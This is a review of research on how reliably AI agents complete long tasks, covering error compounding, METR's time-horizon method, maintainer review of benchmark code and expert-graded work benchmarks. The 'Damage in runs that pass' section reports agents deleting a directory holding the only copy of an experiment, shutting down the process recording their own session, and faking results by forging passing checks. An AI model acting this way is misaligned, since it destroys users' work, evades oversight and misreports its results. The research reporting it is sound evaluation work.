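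Khanal and colleagues compared different tasks rather than lengthening the same ones. Their short software tasks include fixing a bug in one function, and their longest include converting a body of code from Python 2 to Python 3, so the tasks differ in more than length. The researchers also stopped agents after 70 steps or 120,000 input tokens (short pieces of text). These limits would affect long tasks most, so they may have caused some of the failures.

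The paper argues that success falls faster than simple compounding predicts, which would mean that one error makes others more likely. Its main example is Qwen3 30B, which completed 75.8% of the shortest tasks and 22.2% of those lasting 30 minutes to 2 hours. If the longer tasks had four times as many steps, compounding would predict 33%. Under the same assumption, though, success across all ten models fell slightly more slowly than compounding predicts, averaging 50.5% on the longer tasks rather than 46%.

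The strongest models lost less than the average. DeepSeek V3 fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 80% on the longest, while the average for all ten models fell from 76% to 52%. Khanal and colleagues also gave agents a place to keep notes, which should help if forgetting is the main problem on long tasks. For every model, this either made no difference or lowered scores on the longer tasks. Perhaps the agents forgot little that mattered, or perhaps they took poor notes and used up steps taking them.

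### What happens after a mistake

These experiments mostly measure agents' final results. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs step by step to see how agents reach their results. Of these runs, 1,851 came from benchmarks of command-line work, 565 from benchmarks of repairs to real software, and the rest from biological data analysis. Coding and command-line runs averaged about 30 steps, and the longest runs had 200.

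Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake only if the agent committed to something that was wrong given the evidence it had at the time and that led away from a solution. Reading the wrong file didn't count, but deciding on a repair that could never work did. The two people's agreement on which step was the first mistake was 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Model judges then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the coding and command-line runs into types.

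Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. In 38.5% of those runs, they never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong. They caught an error without help in about one run in seven, and usually noticed only after an error message. Failed commands were the most common mistake, but most of them resulted from something earlier, such as a false assumption about the files.

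A run counts as a recovery if it ends in success, whether the agent repaired the mistake or the mistake turned out not to matter. The 30.5% may therefore include mistakes that agents never repaired. It also leaves out the about 43% of failed runs that went wrong gradually, with no single turning point.

Mistakes clustered strongly. In the software repairs, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. At the command line, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. One error often causes the next, but pooling runs from weak and strong models would produce clusters even if no error caused another, because weak models make many mistakes on hard tasks anyway. Sorting the mistakes by type gives more direct evidence of cause. New mistakes made up 58% of the total in the first third of runs and 39% in the last third, and the rest were consequences of earlier mistakes.

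In software repair, agents overlooked their mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. At the command line, they usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because a failing test exposes an error in the code and a passing test confirms the fix, while the command line often has no equivalent. Using the two solve rates as repair rates in the error-correction formula would multiply an agent's 50% horizon by about 3.6 for software repair and 1.2 for command-line work.

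This explanation is plausible, but the two benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in the models that attempted them, and the researchers call the contrast directional. Cuadron and Gupta's experiment is a better test because it changed the feedback and kept the requests the same. The benefit there was smaller, an average of 8 points. That may be because their agents were told only that verification had failed and had one chance to respond, while an agent with a test suite can rerun it after every attempted fix.

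### Damage in runs that pass

A final check can also miss harm an agent does on the way to a correct result. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The build worked and the benchmark scored the task as solved, but the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Another agent shut down the process that was recording its own session, and that run also counted as solved.

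The researchers found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, including those that failed. None was necessary for the task, three-quarters were irreversible, and the agent acknowledged a risk in only 3% of cases. The actions were rare, at fewer than three per hundred runs, and the two model judges looking for them disagreed more about these actions than about most other things. Still, many came late in long runs, when agents were clearing space to keep going, so the risk may grow with length even if the success rate does not fall.

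Some agents also faked their results, for instance by writing placeholder code or forging a passing check. They did this most often in open-ended scientific tasks that had no automatic check to expose it. Faked results may therefore count as successes on hard-to-verify tasks, which would make those tasks look easier for agents than they are.

### Repeated attempts at long tasks

Cuadron and Gupta ran every chain eight times with each model, which shows whether an agent fails on different chains each time or on the same ones. If every attempt had an independent 51% chance of success, at least one of the eight would succeed on 99.7% of chains. In fact, models succeeded at least once on an average of 71% of chains and failed all eight attempts on the other 29%. Different models also tended to fail on the same chains. On the first attempt, all ten models failed on 16% of chains and all ten succeeded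 on another 16%.

Two models with similar success rates can differ a good deal in how predictable they are. GPT-6 Astra completed 53% of attempts and GLM-5.3-Flash 51%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on 64% of the chains, and on those it completed an average of 83% of attempts. GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 78% of the chains, with an average of 66% on those. A user who can check the result would do better with eight attempts from GLM-5.3-Flash, but one who can't would probably prefer GPT-6 Astra, after learning which jobs it can do.

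Khanal and colleagues measured unpredictability in another way, by dividing the variance of success on long tasks by the variance on short ones. The four strongest models had the highest ratios, between 2.4 and 2.6, which they call a mark of capability. But the ratio adds little to the success rates, which mostly determine it. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 50%. MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 93.9% on shorter tasks to 83.2% on longer ones, and that change alone gives a ratio of 2.4, compared with a reported 2.6.

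Rabanser and colleagues also compared consistency across GAIA's three difficulty levels. They found no common pattern, since some models became steadily more consistent on harder tasks and others steadily less. For most models, however, the amount of work the agent did became harder to predict on difficult tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can attempt a task in more ways and don't always choose the same one.

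After each task, the same study asked agents how confident they were. This matters most when the user can't check the result and has to rely on the agent's own assessment. Recent models' stated confidence matched their overall success rates more closely than older models' did. But on GAIA, recent models were no better than older ones at reporting higher confidence when they succeeded than when they failed, and some of the newest were worse. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated overall, but the user can't use its confidence to decide which results to check.

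### Why these results say little about verifiability

Almost every task in these experiments is quick to score, because this kind of study needs scoring it can repeat thousands of times. The results are good evidence that success falls as the number of dependent steps grows, and that undetected errors cause much of the fall. They can't show whether an agent would do worse on a task of the same length that is harder to verify.

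Cuadron and Gupta's outside check comes closest, because it changed what the agent could find out while working. But even without the check, the agents had precise instructions and could write and run their own tests. An agent choosing among six experiments can't run such tests. If undetected errors do as much harm in research as they did in the chains, the effect on such work could be large, but nobody has measured it with this design.

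The experiments also lack a human baseline. The developers' code passed every test in Cuadron and Gupta's chains only because the researchers discarded any chain in which it didn't. It is unknown how often a programmer would successfully complete the same 20 requests without feedback and with no memory of the earlier ones.

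## Task suites timed against human experts

METR's time-horizon measurements supply the human times that those experiments lack, but with less control over what differs between short and long tasks.

### How METR estimates a horizon

The method starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has precise instructions and a program that scores the result. METR also requires each task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems therefore count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Spending days debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem, counts as one long task.

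METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If two people succeed in 40 and 90 minutes, the length is √(40 × 90) = 60 minutes. When METR has no usable human times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate. It did this for 29% of the tasks in the suite it used for most of 2026, by Nguyen and Fithian's count.

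The agent then attempts each task, typically six or eight times, within limits on time and on how much text it can process. The scoring program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR also looks for attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and human reviewers decide whether to change those scores.

METR then fits the logistic curve described earlier by choosing the 50% horizon and the slope that make the observed passes and failures most likely. METR groups similar tasks into families and weights each task in a family of *n* by 1/√*n*, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

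An invented example with five tasks and six attempts at each shows what the fit does:

| Human time | Passes out of six | Observed success rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 | 100% | 82% |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 33% | 68% |
| 1 hour | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 4 | 67% | 32% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 0% | 18% |

The fitted curve crosses 50% at 60 minutes and 80% at 17 minutes, which are the agent's 50% and 80% horizons. The agent did better on the two-hour task than on the half-hour one, but the curve can only fall as tasks get longer, so both results count as deviations from the trend.

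Finally, METR estimates the uncertainty with the bootstrap. It redraws the data at random many times, allowing repeats, and fits a new curve to each redraw. It draws task families first, then tasks within them, then attempts. The 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

In the example, the 50% horizon would be 110 minutes if a redraw included the two-hour task twice and left out the half-hour task, and 33 minutes if it did the reverse. More attempts at the same five tasks would do little to narrow this range, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite. METR considers this the main source of uncertainty in its real estimates too, and says it often amounts to a factor of two in each direction.

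### From 170 tasks to 200-hour tasks

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Their suite had 170 tasks from three sources: RE-Bench, a small set of long AI research engineering problems; HCAST, a larger and more varied set of software tasks; and 66 new short tasks, some of which take a person only seconds. They found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

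In January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1 enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat.

These changes also made measured progress faster. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The models were the same, although METR measured fewer of them on the new suite, so most of the apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks.

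METR updated its measurements again on 20 November 2026, adding more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, including one it estimates would take a person 200 hours. Kinniment and colleagues found that the 50% horizon, which reaches 27 hours for public models, was doubling about every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, and the interval corresponds to yearly growth of between about fivefold and fiftyfold.

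The November rate is much faster than the original paper's seven-month doubling time, but it isn't evidence of a further acceleration during 2026. On the January suite, the doubling time was 131 days (about 4.3 months) for models since 2023 and 89 days (about 2.9 months) for models since 2024, and both fall inside the November interval.

### Why intervals grow near the top of a suite

Estimates can become very imprecise when a model gets close to the limit of a suite. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, which is less than half the upper end of that interval.

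The five-task example shows why. Suppose a stronger agent always passes the four shorter tasks and passes the four-hour task half the time. Its estimated horizon is four hours. But about a third of redraws will leave out the four-hour task (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and the remaining data will contain no failures, so they will put no upper limit on the horizon. METR's real suite has more long tasks, but the upper end of the interval still depends on the few that a strong model fails.

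A few tasks can also move the central estimate. The January suite included five publicly available tasks from RE-Bench. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. When METR left out all public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7. The same change shifted the horizons of most other models by 5% to 10%.

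Anthropic told METR that the model hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR thinks a more likely explanation is that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems, which is what the RE-Bench tasks are. The 12-hour figure may therefore have been right for that mix of tasks but too high for software work in general.

Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote that this forecast already felt much too conservative. In November, the longest measured horizon was 27 hours, close to the January forecast.

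If horizons grew from 12 hours to 27 in the nine months between the two measurements, they doubled every 7.7 months, less than half as fast as Kinniment and colleagues report. If they instead doubled every 3.6 months, 27 hours in November implies about 5 hours in February, just below the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. Either the 12-hour estimate was too high, or the new tasks are harder for agents than old tasks of the same length. If the new tasks are harder, horizons from different versions of the suite aren't on the same scale.

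### The cost of adding long tasks

Adding long tasks narrows the intervals. With twice as many tasks of eight hours or more, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

Long tasks are expensive to time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the limits of such tests, calculates that having two people complete each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. At the same hourly rate, 50 tasks of 200 hours would take 20,000 hours and cost over six million dollars. This gives researchers a reason to estimate the lengths of the longest tasks instead of measuring them. Errors in human times affect the trend less than the horizons themselves, because an error that makes all tasks look twice as long doubles every horizon but does not change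 the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that varying the treatment of these errors changed doubling times by less than 10%.

Even with more money, it may be hard to build long tasks that are both realistic and easy to time and score. A reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a post that criticises the small number of long tasks, argues that most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't fully self-contained. For example, a month-long project usually involves asking colleagues for information and revising the aims. These features make it harder to time people and to write a scoring program. Removing them allows designers to score the task fairly, but makes it less like most work of that length.

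The November suite can measure longer horizons than its predecessor, whose results METR regarded as unreliable above 16 hours. Its longest tasks are about 200 hours, roughly seven times the longest measured horizon. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach that length in about ten months, and the uncertainty intervals will start to widen before then.

### What predicts failure besides length

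Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 yes-or-no properties and called the total "messiness". The properties include limited resources, irreversible mistakes, an environment that changes while the agent works, and no provided way to check the work. Agents did worse on messier tasks than length alone would predict, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks.

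One of these properties is close to verifiability, in the sense of whether the agent can check its work during the task. But the total score combines it with 15 others, so the result can't show how much of the effect comes from the agent being unable to check its work. For example, a task may be messy because its resources are limited, even though the agent can test its work every minute.

The range of messiness was also narrow. The average task had about three of the 16 properties and none had more than eight, while Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. The similar rates of improvement on clean and slightly messy tasks are therefore weak evidence about work as messy as a research project.

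Kinniment and colleagues report a similar pattern for cost. Agents do somewhat worse on costlier tasks than on cheaper tasks of the same length, but the doubling times are similar. How much we can learn from this about verifiability depends on why the tasks are costly. A task might be expensive because it uses a lot of computing power, needs a rare specialist or takes an expert days to grade, and only the last of these bears directly on verifiability. Expensive computing could still matter indirectly, because an agent that can run only one large experiment has few chances to find its mistakes.

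Equal doubling times keep the ratio between the two horizons constant, so they don't mean that agents are catching up on the harder kind of task. If the horizon on messy tasks is a quarter of the horizon on clean ones, and both double every 3.6 months, agents will reach any given length on messy tasks about seven months later than on clean tasks. This delay stays constant, while the difference between the horizons in hours keeps growing.

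Some unexplained failures have more ordinary causes. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, which examines where agents' success rates differ from what task length predicts, notes that some tasks use outside websites. If a website changes after METR has timed people on a task, the task may be harder or easier for the agent than it was for them.

METR later found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. In some fields, task length may not be a useful measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video understanding in which the time humans took was only weakly related to agents' success, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A figure such as 27 hours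 therefore describes a particular collection of mostly software tasks, and no general factor converts it to other work.

### How closely the tasks resemble real work

METR warns against treating its chart as a forecast of when AI will replace workers. It says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a professional's eight-hour day, because most jobs involve other people and have measures of success that no program can score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely researchers, engineers and businesspeople nonetheless share the chart, often with the suggestion that models may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

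How long a task takes also depends on how well the person knows the project. METR times people who have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelance contractor could finish in two hours. Someone who had worked on the same code for a year might need much less time. If so, a model with a two-hour horizon can do only a fraction of what that person gets done in two hours.

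Naam argues that the mismatch is very large in practice. Naam estimates that, at 80% success, the horizons implied by METR's trend are 33 times those in OpenAI's records of its own work and 41 times those in Google's. Naam calculated the implied horizons by converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into task lengths, rather than using horizons that METR measured. For the best models on 1 September 2026, this conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. METR's November measurements reached that length only at 50% success, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. The true ratios are therefore probably smaller than Naam's, although a substantial gap could remain.

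METR has responded to this criticism by changing the tasks. The November update included longer and more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks of judgement, such as designing a new evaluation. Models did poorly on the judgement tasks, according to Newsroom America. These additions make the suite more realistic, but the objection to the 27-hour figure still applies, because that figure comes from tasks with checkable answers.

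### Whether equal steps on the chart are equal improvements

METR's chart uses a logarithmic scale, so an increase from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much space as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two increases are equally hard to achieve. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability from the students' right and wrong answers. They treated 26 AI models as the students and the 228 tasks of the January suite as the questions.

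METR's curve assumes that difficulty for AI rises by the same amount each time human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from the data instead. Their result was close to METR's assumption over most of the range, but difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

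To check that their curve wasn't just fitting noise, they divided the task families into five groups, fitted the curve on four and predicted the results on the fifth. They compared its predictions with those from a version of METR's curve that gives every model the same slope. Their curve did better on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models the two curves were nearly identical, so the flat region is not a reason to doubt recent 50% horizons.

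Part of the rise on the chart, from GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes to the models that reached half an hour, required little improvement. The smooth exponential trend mostly survives after accounting for this. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did.

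In their model, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on every task by the same factor. Each doubling on METR's chart therefore improves those odds by nearly the same factor, even where it doesn't correspond to tasks that are twice as hard. The chart seems to be a good measure of how fast models are improving at these tasks, but a less reliable guide to how long a task they can handle.

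Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, objects more broadly that benchmarks may show that one model is better than another without showing how much better, because a small gain in score can be a large gain in usefulness, or the reverse. The match with estimated abilities doesn't answer this objection. A constant improvement in the odds is a consistent unit, but raising a success rate from 50% to 80% might matter little to someone who can check every result and a great deal to someone who can't.

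Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the relationship between task length and difficulty could become flat or steep again on tasks longer than those in the January suite. This matters now because the November suite extends from about 30 hours to 200. Horizons will shoot up with little real improvement in the models if difficulty barely rises over that range, and will stall despite continued improvement if it rises steeply. Researchers can't tell which is happening just by adding longer tasks, so they will also need to estimate the tasks' difficulty separately from their length.

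The exact shape of the curve matters less for comparing models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler (2026)* applied METR's method, which fits a logistic curve, to a public collection of mathematical programming problems. It also tried exponential decay, the curve that a constant hazard rate predicts. The two curves gave closely matching model rankings and time horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats the logistic curve as a convenient summary specific to one benchmark, rather than an explanation of how models fail.

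### Length and verifiability in timed suites

The timed suites give good evidence that agents succeed less often on software tasks that take people longer. The relationship holds across hundreds of varied tasks and many generations of models, although success rates barely change between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. The experiments that lengthen a fixed task are better evidence that length itself causes the failures, but METR's suites show a similar pattern in more realistic work.

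This evidence covers few tasks that are hard to verify, because a task can enter the main suite only if a program can score it. That rule excludes most work that is slow or expensive to check, or whose quality people might dispute. For example, choosing the best of six experiments wouldn't qualify unless somebody already knew the answer. Comparing a 10-minute task with a 10-hour task in the suite therefore shows how success changes with length when results are easy to check, but not whether it would fall more steeply when they are hard to check.

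Tasks vary somewhat in what agents can check for themselves. Two tasks might both have a hidden scoring program, while only one gives the agent tests to run as it works. Researchers could match such tasks for length and subject and compare success rates. This would isolate one part of verifiability, feedback during the work, without requiring expert graders.

A passing score from an automatic check wouldn't show that the work is good. A program that scores a software repair may check that the code gives the right outputs, but not whether another engineer could understand it or safely add to it. If long tasks have more of these unscored requirements, automatic scoring will overstate agents' success most on long tasks, where their reliability is in question. METR has found that agents' performance drops substantially when the scoring covers the work as a whole.

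## Work graded by experts instead of automatic tests

The clearest way to find out what an automatic test misses is to have a person grade the same work. METR has done this twice with software.

### The same code graded twice

The first study, in METR's *Research Update* (2025), gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR ran the tests that the developers had written for their own solutions on the agent's work. The agent never saw those tests, and METR discarded attempts in which the agent had found the developers' solution online.

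The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of attempts, with a 95% interval of 19% to 57%. METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged whether the project could merge it into the codebase without substantial extra work. None of the 15 was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. The table shows how many had each kind of problem.

| Problem | Of 4 attempts that passed the tests | Of 11 attempts that failed them |
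|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Too few tests for the new code | 4 | 10 |
| Documentation missing or poor | 3 | 8 (two tasks needed none) |
| Formatting or typing errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other poor code quality | 2 | 7 |

One task was to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji in half. The agent's version passed the automatic tests and did the same job as the developers' version. But it reimplemented something the project already had a function for, and it lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it. The average estimate for attempts that passed the automatic tests was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the developers took to write their solutions from scratch.

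These estimates and the merge rate of zero are rough. Even if 10% of the agent's attempts were mergeable, a sample of 15 would contain none about one time in five.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger study with better-qualified graders. (PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project's code.) METR used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects that counts a solution as correct if it passes a set of tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models to problems from three of the projects. METR mixed in 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted, and did not tell the maintainers which solutions came from people.

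The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written solutions, although all of them had previously passed the tests and been merged into the project. To correct for this inconsistency, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%. The published counts imply that the models' code passed the tests on about 56% of problems and that maintainers would have merged about 21%, or 31% after the correction. METR reports an average gap of 35 percentage points without the correction and 24 with it. Even with the correction, maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass the tests.

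The correction assumes that the only mistake maintainers make is rejecting good code. If they also accept some bad code, dividing by 68% makes the models look better than they are. The 68% also can't serve as a human baseline, because the human-written solutions had already gone through review and revision, while the agents had a single attempt and no feedback. METR says the study doesn't compare AI with people under equal conditions.

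Maintainers' strictness about the final decision doesn't fully explain the gap. METR also asked them how far along each solution was towards being mergeable, and they rated 85% of the human-written solutions at 80% or higher. When METR used 80% as the threshold for success, the models' scores were still about half their scores on the automatic tests.

Maintainers rejected solutions because the code didn't fix the problem, broke something else or was poorly written, and how common each reason was varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where code that passed didn't solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, fewer solutions failed the tests and more failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Claude models.

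OpenAI has also pointed out that developers write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where only one of 27 problems had a solution that the tests rejected but maintainers accepted. A more serious worry is that models may have seen the problems in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended another one. Memorised solutions would probably raise both the test scores and the merge rates.

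The choice of grader greatly affects the time horizon. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when tests graded its work and 8 minutes when maintainers did. Both figures are uncertain because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and the fitted curves extend beyond the data. It's even less clear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but this difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release.

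### Missing requirements and missing ability

Scores would drop under a maintainer's review even if every part of the job were easy, because automatic tests check one or two of the requirements and a maintainer checks all of them. Strict scoring of long projects has the same effect. These results therefore don't by themselves show that agents can't do the parts of the job that no test covers.

Agents may also neglect requirements they could meet if someone pointed them out. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems with quality and project conventions. A human developer who forgets the documentation adds it after a reviewer comments, but the agents in these studies got no such feedback.

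The first study gives some evidence against the idea that agents fail most on whatever is hardest to check. A program can check formatting in seconds, and the agent was instructed to run any such checks the project had. It still made formatting or typing errors in 11 of 15 attempts. "Other poor code quality", the most subjective item on the list, was a problem in only nine. The main function, which the tests did cover, was wrong in 12. Fifteen attempts by one early-2025 model can't settle the matter, but they do show that some requirements the tests omit are easy to verify.

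Users face the whole gap between passing tests and usable code, whatever its cause. A 60% benchmark score overstates the chance of getting usable code, because about half the code that passes the tests isn't usable. Neither study had many tasks longer than a few hours, so it is unknown whether that share grows with task length.

### Comparison with a professional's finished work

In two larger benchmarks, graders compare an agent's work with work a specialist has already done. Both benchmarks use long tasks and cover much more than software, but their results seem hard to reconcile at first.

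*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work and supplied a finished version of each. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. For a subset of 220 tasks, other people in the same occupation read each request and ranked unlabelled attempts at it. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

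A GDPval grader can prefer the agent's work, prefer the professional's or declare a tie. The usual headline figure adds wins and ties. An unfinished report gets no partial credit and loses unless the grader thinks it is at least as good as the professional's. But many losing entries would still have been usable. When more experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they rated 29% of it as bad or catastrophic and 23% as better than the professional's. Most of the rest was acceptable but weaker.

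*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI agents produce work that a client would accept. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, such as product animations, architectural drawings and video games. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average, although half took less than 12. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the majority decides whether it passes. To pass, the agent's work must meet the client's brief as well as the freelancer's does, and a reasonable client must be willing to accept it. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate.

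A tie therefore counts as a success here too. Partial work gets no credit, so an animation with one broken scene scores the same as an empty file. To detect smaller improvements, Mazeika and colleagues also have evaluators judge which of two agents' attempts at the same project is closer to acceptable. They turn these judgments into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, with the freelancers' work set at 1,000. The best agent in the original study had a rating of 509 and an automation rate of 2.5%.

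| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Research, writing, spreadsheets and slides | Design, 3D models, video and audio |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Question for the grader | Which piece of work is better? | Is it as good as the freelancer's, and would a client accept it? |
| Ties | Reported separately, then usually added to wins | Count as passes |
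| Partial work | No separate credit | No credit in the automation rate, some in the Elo rating |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The scores in the last row come from Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. Both figures include ties, so ties don't explain the difference. With wins alone, GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval would still have been 60%. Brand and Burnham point to the longer freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index and to the weakness of current models at work with images, sound and video. The agents' setup may also have held them back, because the first ones to attempt the freelance projects had one hour for each and little of the software a designer would use.

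The strictness of the standard probably also matters. A professional asked to choose between two reports may prefer the agent's because it is clearer, even if it contains an error that would make a client send it back. When graders are unsure, making them choose pushes the score towards the middle, but if they are asked whether the work is acceptable, they can reject anything doubtful. Nobody has had the same graders apply both standards to the same work, so it isn't known how much of the 70-point difference comes from the standard rather than the work.

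Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen quickly. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) had first reported 16.1% for Fable 5, when the model had finished only 218 of the 240 projects. Even if it had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%.

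Some of this rise comes from better working conditions for the agents, not just better models. Agents now get up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticises the work until it approves the result or the project reaches its spending limit. The limit was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. These conditions alone did little for older models. Claude Opus 4.5 had some of the improvements and still scored only about 4%.

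The benchmarks also differ on how task length affects success. In GDPval, agents did best on tasks of under two hours, and their win rate fell steadily as tasks got longer. In the Remote Labor Index, success was flat or rose slightly with the time the freelancer had taken. The Center for AI Safety explains this by the variety of the work. A skilled musician can quickly transcribe a piece of music, which current agents still can't do, while an agent can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours. A moderate decline would also be hard to see in the Remote Labor Index, because a score of 15.8% means about 38 successful projects, divided into several groups by length.

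Both benchmarks provide better evidence than coding tests about work whose quality people could dispute, but weaker evidence about work that is slow to verify. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Both benchmarks also exclude work that depends on talking to other people, and their tasks come with instructions on what to do. In a side experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, and GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Choosing among six experiments with no brief or client is even less like the tasks in either benchmark.

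### Scoring against a rubric

Unlike an overall verdict, a rubric shows what was wrong with the work, because the grader scores each requirement separately. Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics first but abandoned them after finding that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixture of checks to try to avoid this. Its 77 tasks include planning trips, comparing products and researching a market, with an average of 7.6 criteria per task. A program checks anything that needs only arithmetic or a correct file format. A model compares the agent's factual claims with the web pages it cites. A model judge then scores each part of the result from 1 to 5, using descriptions that at least three people agreed on in advance. To pass, an agent needs an overall score of 85% and at least a 3 on every part.

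Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 shared the highest pass rate, 54.5%. That number depends heavily on the choice of 85%, as the results for Opus 5.5 show:

| Overall score needed to pass | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed by Claude Opus 5.5 | 86% | 75% | 55% | 34% | 12% |

The ranking of models hardly changes between the 75% and 90% cut-offs, so the benchmark is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a user will be satisfied.

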